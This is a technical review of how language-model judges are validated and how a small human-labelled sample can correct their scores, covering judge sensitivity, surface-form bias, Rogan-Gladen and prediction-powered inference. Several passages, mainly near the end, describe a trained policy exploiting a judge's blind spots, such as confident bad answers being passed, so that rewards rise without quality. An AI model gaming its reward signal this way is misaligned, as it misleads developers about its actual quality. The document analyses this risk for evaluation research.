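A judge's invariance is the share of construct-preserving edits that leave its verdict unchanged. Its sensitivity is the share of construct-changing edits that change its verdict. Neither number is enough alone. A judge that approves every sentence has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, and each averages 0.5 across the two numbers.

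Three people decided which edits should change the verdict, because a language model might have shared the judges' blind spots. They labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair had been edited, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from other families. The final set had 246 edits that strengthened the claim and 96 that did not.

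Seven judges then graded sentences from four domains. The team turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept that judge's invariance at 0.90 or above. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference (an invariance of 0.945) and after only 32% of those that should have (a sensitivity of 0.319). Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges detected wider scope better than stronger commitment, and removing a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

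The size of the gap depends partly on the method. Invariance is high partly because the team chose cut-offs that made it high. The preserving edits also exclude any that add length, because the annotators could not agree on whether those edits left the claim unchanged. And a judge may change its grade in response to an edit without changing its verdict. If it grades the original sentence 4 and the edited one 3, and the cut-off is 2.75, both sentences pass and the test counts the edit as missed.

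The construct is also narrow, and none of the seven judges was a flagship model. The study is good evidence that a judge can be stable but insensitive to what it is supposed to measure, but the 0.319 may not apply to helpfulness or to the strongest judges. The team also claims in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and commitment in opposite ways, but reports later in the paper that it has not measured this.

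### Labels that surface form can predict

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier validation studies missed this insensitivity because a scorer can match many of the labels in common test sets without measuring quality. They trained simple predictors that were given only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. The table shows how often the predictors picked the preferred answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

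| Test set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper gives this range, 55% to 67%, for five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has no result on this test because it rates answers one at a time.

A judge that matches 85% of MT-Bench's votes is 35 points above guessing but only about 18 points above a program with no understanding of the answers. The 85% alone isn't enough to tell how much of the agreement comes from a shared view of quality and how much from a shared taste in style. The comparison doesn't show that the judge relies on surface form, and such simple features can't explain all of its agreement. Chen and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the best surface predictor's result next to the judge's.

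They don't know why MT-Bench's votes are so predictable, but they suggest that people may largely prefer longer answers. Another possibility is that the predictor identifies which model wrote each answer. MT-Bench's answers come from only six models of very different quality, and the character sequences are long enough to include whole words. A predictor that learned to spot GPT-4's style would get many votes right even if no voter cared about style.

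The result also makes Norman and colleagues' tiny length correlations on MT-Bench surprising. Their judges matched about 83% of the untied votes. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated to surface form, their verdicts would match the surface predictor's on roughly 61% of pairs. Either length contributes little to the predictor's success, or the correlation doesn't capture all of the judges' dependence on length.

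RewardBench's designers tried to control for length by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, but this made the preferred answer more often the shorter one. Chen and colleagues found that the preferred answer was longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 59.7%. A reward model that unfairly penalises long answers, as several newer ones do on mathematics problems, could therefore score higher on the benchmark. RM-Bench handles style better by presenting every pair at three levels of style, which is probably why its labels are the hardest to predict.

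### Doubts about the human criterion

Chehbouni and colleagues question the human judgements used to validate LLM judges. They identify four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. The evidence for the first is normally a correlation between the LLM's scores and existing human ratings. This correlation can't establish validity if researchers collected the ratings with vague instructions or for another purpose.

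Their main example is SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings for qualities such as fluency. The original annotators compared five summaries side by side and rated them from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written, grammatical sentences. Three later papers validated LLM judges against SummEval's fluency ratings:

- One wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3.
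- One kept the original definition but told the judge that the lowest score meant "disfluency", which refers to a problem with speech. It used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100.
- One gave no definition and asked either which of two summaries was more fluent or for a score from 1 to 10.

A judge whose scores correlate with the human ratings despite these changes has passed a fairly demanding test. But we can't tell whether its scores reflect fluency or just general quality, which would also correlate with the ratings.

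Evidence suggests that judges often form general impressions. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges scored answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. Rank correlations between most of the criteria exceeded 0.93. Some correlation is legitimate, since correct answers are often complete as well, but completeness and conciseness should sometimes conflict. The criteria also explained the overall verdicts poorly, leaving 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for one open model when it did not write out its reasoning. All four judges are now old, so newer ones may separate the criteria better.

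Other research is more favourable to judges, though it doesn't respond directly to Chehbouni and colleagues. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 judges agreed with human annotators in a human-like way, on a task where the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.80. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies the MT-Bench argument to three narrow questions, including whether a model had merely memorised a law. Its judges' kappas with the combined labels of five experts were 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. Using combined labels favours the judge a little, because they contain less noise than one expert's labels, but the judge also agreed well with each expert separately, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88.

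These results weaken Chehbouni and colleagues' objection for narrow, clearly defined questions on which experts largely agree. The objection is much stronger for the most common judging task, deciding which of two answers is better overall.

### Replacing one judge with another

Developers also have to switch judges as new models appear, and a system's score may then change even though its answers haven't. Yang and colleagues used four datasets to test one upgrade path through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and another through four successive MiniMax releases.

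Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, the larger model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 46% for the smaller one. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most about two percentage points on the three datasets of answer pairs. A different model did best on each of those datasets.

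Two judges may not be interchangeable even if their accuracy doesn't differ significantly. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they can disagree on as many as 30%, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard. A developer who changes judges should therefore rescore older systems with the new judge before comparing them with newer ones.

Using several judges at once is a common remedy, but it helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, about what Yang and colleagues measured when they sampled a MiniMax judge repeatedly, the vote is right only 71% of the time. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlations were at least 0.94. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Panels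 may still be useful, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge.

Debate between judges produced much larger changes. The smallest Qwen3 judge became about 30 points more accurate when it debated a much stronger model. But the software treated any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so the gain may not come from the debate.

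### Reliability statistics that describe the test

Some researchers have started to evaluate judges with statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed to study exams. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some of these statistics mostly describe the answers a judge is marking rather than the judge.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might or might not make. Zhu chose which points each answer made, so the correct marks were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its responses were usable. It marked 4.7% of the points incorrectly.

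One of the statistics is KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the perfect marks. Someone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore give a flawless judge practically the same grade. The value comes mainly from the answers. For *K* points whose marks have an average correlation of *r* with each other, a standard version of the coefficient is

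*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

With *K* = 10 and *r* = 0.098, the coefficient is 0.52. An answer that made one point was only slightly more likely to make another, which keeps the coefficient low however accurately the judge marks. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Readers can easily mistake a second statistic, the dependability index, for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. At pass marks of four to seven points, the judge's decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time, but the index was 0.52 to 0.74. Even for the perfect marks, the index was only 0.54 to 0.68.

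The statistics are sound for the questions psychologists designed them to answer. KR-20 measures a checklist's internal consistency. To measure the judge's errors, a developer needs correct labels for at least some answers, and those labels can also be used to correct the judge's average score. In this study, the labels showed that the judge was lenient: it credited 10.4% of the points an answer didn't make and missed only 0.1% of those it did. These error rates are far more useful than a coefficient of 0.52, which doesn't reveal the leniency. The study used one judge and artificial answers, so other judges will have different error rates, but what KR-20 measures doesn't depend on those rates.

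In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested judges without labels by building pairs whose correct verdict is obvious. Dark current is the small current a light sensor produces even in darkness. They gave judges two empty answers or two identical ones, and counted every choice of a winner as an error. They also compared answers that covered the same required points in different words. A judge that picks the same text in both orders has a stable preference for the wording, while one that picks the same position shows only position bias.

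Llama-3.1-8B often chose a winner between equally good answers, while two larger Qwen2.5 models did not. Telling the largest model to be stricter about declaring a winner stopped it from choosing between equally good answers, but also made it call a tie on some pairs where one answer covered one more required point than the other. The instruction raised the model's threshold for declaring a winner without making it better at telling the answers apart.

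### Judges that pick answers or supply rewards

A judge that is good enough to compare two systems over thousands of prompts may still be poor at picking the best of several answers to one prompt. This table uses invented scores to show how.

| Prompt | Quality of answers A and B | Judge's scores for A and B | Judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.9 | B, the worse answer |
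| Hard | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.3 | B, the worse answer |

Across the four answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with quality because it correctly gives lower scores to answers to the hard prompt, but it picks the worse answer for both prompts.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Picking answers by its scores gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given.

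One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Having it compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could often identify the better answer even when it had given both the same score. The benefit was less consistent when it chose among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

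The 21% is probably somewhat too low. Landesberg took the reference scores from an existing dataset without checking them. If they contain errors, the highest reference score partly reflects luck, and even a perfect judge would fall short of 100%. The four answers also came from closely related Llama models, which makes the choice harder. But best-of-n usually draws all its answers from one model, so developers can expect close choices in practice.

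Ties also matter when a judge supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. With GRPO, for example, a policy learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. Landesberg did not test training.

A judge's insensitivity could do more damage than its tied scores. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit whatever a judge can't distinguish. If removing a hedge rarely lowers the reward, training does little to preserve the policy's hedges, and even a small preference for brevity or confidence elsewhere in the reward could eliminate them. This remains a prediction, since Chen and colleagues did not train a policy. Before training, a developer can check for the problem by deleting justified hedges from the policy's own answers and seeing whether the judge's scores fall.

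## Correcting a judge's scores with a small human-labelled sample

A developer who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate a system's true pass rate without having people check every answer. The calculation uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

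Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and it passes 60% of system A's answers. It passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so if θ is the true share of good answers,

0.60 = 0.90θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

This gives θ = 0.50, so the judge overrates system A by 10 points. The general solution is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

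Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.6 for this one. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the correction fails when J is 0, because the judge then passes good and bad answers equally often and its verdicts carry no information about the true rate.

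An imperfect judge also makes systems look more alike than they are. With these error rates, a system with a true rate of 20% scores 42% and one with a true rate of 90% scores 84%. The judge overrates every system whose true rate is below 75% and underrates every system above it.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. With 20 good and 20 bad labelled answers, the corrected rate for system A has a standard error of 10 points, which is as large as the bias that the correction removes.

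### Error rates that differ between systems

A judge's error rates may differ between systems, for instance because it gives higher scores to one system's style. Suppose system B has a true rate of 55%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 on B's answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 55% |
| Judge's pass rate | 60% | 51% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 50% | 55% |
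| Both corrected with the error rates from system A | 50% | 35% |

The judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Correcting each system's score with its own error rates fixes the order, but using system A's error rates for both widens the false gap from 9 points to 15. Developers still have a reason to use one system's error rates for both, because they then need to label only that system's answers.

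*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same reversal in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A third model, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
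|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but it scored well below Qwen on the raw verdicts and even further below after the shared correction, with intervals that excluded zero in both cases. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by 11, so the separate correction produced an interval too wide to be useful. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

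A developer could have spotted the biology problem by comparing the judge's J on the two models. The same check would have passed in mathematics, where the J values (0.40 and 0.52) did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were practically tied. Fiedler recommends publishing J with intervals for every system, but does not treat passing the check as proof that sharing a correction is safe.

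### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. The developer has people label a random sample of the system's answers, runs the judge on both the sample and a much larger unlabelled set, and calculates

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones

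A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. If people pass 100 of 200 labelled answers from system A and the judge passes 120 of the same 200, the human score minus the judge's score averages −0.10. Adding this to the judge's 60% pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 50% for A's pass rate.

With a random sample, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. The judge's quality affects only the precision. For *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled answers, the standard error is

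√(variance of the judge's verdicts / *n* + variance of the differences / *m*)

The judge's verdicts on system A have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. They differ from people's verdicts on 20% of answers, so the differences have a variance of 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19. With 10,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled answers, the standard error is √(0.24/10,000 + 0.19/200), or 0.031. The 200 labels alone would give √(0.25/200), or 0.035. Reaching 0.031 without the judge would take about 257 labels, so using it saves the developer about 57. Running the judge on more answers would hardly reduce the standard error, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

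A weak judge can make this estimate less precise than the labels alone. If a judge is wrong on 30% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and half of the answers are good, the differences have a variance of 0.30, and 200 labels do the work of only 167 or so. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by tuning how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

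Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for system A is about 0.61. The table compares the methods using a labelled sample of about 100 good and 100 bad answers.

| Method | Standard error for system A | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.046 | 116 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.031 | 257 |
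| *PPI++* | 0.028 | 316 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than using no judge. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and doesn't use the direct evidence they give about the true pass rate, which is that people passed half of the labelled answers. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts and large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that *PPI++* with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be with these data.

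That limits how many human labels a judge can save. If *r* is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, *m* human labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give an estimate as precise as at most *m*/(1 − *r*²) human labels alone, no matter how many answers the judge marks. For system A, *r* is 0.61 and the limit is 320 labels. Doubling the effective number of labels requires a correlation of 0.71. When half of the answers are good, a judge reaches this correlation if it is right about 85% of the time on both good and bad answers.

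Comparing two systems takes more labels than measuring one. With 200 labels for each system, *PPI++* would on average recover system B's true 5-point lead, but with a standard error of 3.7 points if the samples are independent. The correction removes the false ranking, but the developer would need more than 400 labels per system to establish that B is better.

*PPI++* was also the only method in Fiedler's biology test to put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other. A chance imbalance in the labelled answers may explain the overstatement. *PPI++* relies mostly on the labels when a judge is weak, which would also explain why the two judges led to nearly the same wrong figure.

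### What the corrections have saved with real judges

Lee and colleagues asked when it is better to use a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge than to measure the system directly. They applied the Rogan-Gladen correction and assumed unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, correcting it can be the better use of the labels only when that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, correction is better for systems whose true rate of good answers is between 17% and 83%.

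None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Human labels alone would have given a more precise answer on those data. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini already met the condition, so the same kind of judge can be worth correcting on one task and not on another.

They also tested whether the correction removes bias. They estimated the win rates of six older models from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the labelled sample, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The judge's uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

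Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They took human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three competitors, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and kept a random 10% as labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Both were poor at predicting the votes, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

- 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen, which rules out almost nothing
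- 35 to 44 points with prediction-powered inference
- 27 to 30 points with *PPI++*

Chen and colleagues conclude that *PPI++* and its equivalents offer the best trade-off, which is clearly true among the corrections. But the 41 to 49 labels in each sample would on their own give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points, by the ordinary formula for a percentage. In theory, *PPI++* intervals should never be wider than that, so their extra width here probably comes from estimating them with so few labels. Using these judges does not appear to have reduced the number of labels needed.

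The experiment is stronger evidence against uncorrected scores. In three of the six combinations of judge and competitor, the interval computed from only the judge's verdicts never contained the true win rate. Such an interval reflects only the number of answers, so judging more of them narrows it without moving it closer to the true win rate.

### Where the labelled sample must come from

Both corrections can go wrong if the labels come from another system's answers, but in different ways. Suppose a developer corrects system A's score using labels from an older system whose true pass rate was 75%, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. The judge also passed 75% of the older system's answers, so the average difference between human and judge verdicts was zero. Prediction-powered inference would therefore leave system A's score at 60%, while Rogan-Gladen would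 give the correct 50%.

Lee and colleagues consider this an important advantage of Rogan-Gladen, since developers often reuse old labels. The advantage lasts only as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's results show how badly the correction can fail when they change. Labelling a fresh random sample from each system removes the need to choose between the two methods, because neither then relies on labels from another system. A policy also needs a new sample after further training, since its answers will have changed.

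The labelled sample must also be separate from the answers used to tune the judge. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the labelled answers, the judge will probably make fewer errors on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare break another common assumption, that sampling does not depend on the votes already collected. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for this case and reports that most earlier work on evaluating AI with these corrections makes that assumption.

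Corrected estimates of rare events can be especially uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review items to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether the items in 65,704 pairs were similar. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which is much better than the judges of chatbot answers. But the specificity was estimated from only 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which GPT-5.4 misjudged, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of a group of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, but it could be anywhere from zero to 4.5%. The researchers include this uncertainty in their intervals, though they still have to assume the error rates are the same across all the pairs.

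In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked conversations with deployed AI agents that carry out transactions. It flagged no defects in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula can only return zero or a negative number, so it could not correct for the missed defects. Given a randomly chosen labelled sample, prediction-powered inference would have returned that sample's defect rate, because a judge that always gives the same verdict contributes nothing to the estimate.

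### Human errors and single answers

All of these methods treat the human labels as true. If annotators disagree or make mistakes, the corrected score estimates how often those annotators would pass the system's answers. Suppose they wrongly fail 10% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. A system with a true pass rate of 80% would then have a corrected rate of 74%, and collecting more labels from them would narrow the confidence interval around 74% without moving it towards 80%. If the annotators and the judge both favour confident answers, the correction will leave that bias in place, because it removes only the judge's errors that the annotators don't share.

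Correcting the average also does not correct the reward for a single answer. Lee and colleagues describe their method as adjusting the final score after the judge has given its verdicts, which leaves the judge unchanged. A developer learns from the corrected rate that half of system A's answers are good, but not which ones. A quarter of the answers that the judge passes are bad, and in training they would earn the same reward as the good ones.

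Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to individual verdicts doesn't help. A pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5, so the order is unchanged and the gap grows from 1 to 1.67. For a policy trained under a drift penalty, this is equivalent to cutting the penalty weight β by 40%.

If the judge's errors were random, training could still push the policy in the right direction, because good answers would score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.3. But a policy can exploit errors that follow a pattern, such as passing bad answers that sound confident, and the judge's specificity on the policy's answers then falls towards zero. If the judge ended up passing everything, correcting its score with the old error rates would put the share of good answers at an impossible 117%.

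A new labelled sample would reveal the problem, but only after the policy had learned to exploit it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This could expose a pattern in the errors before training, if the developer checks the right groups.
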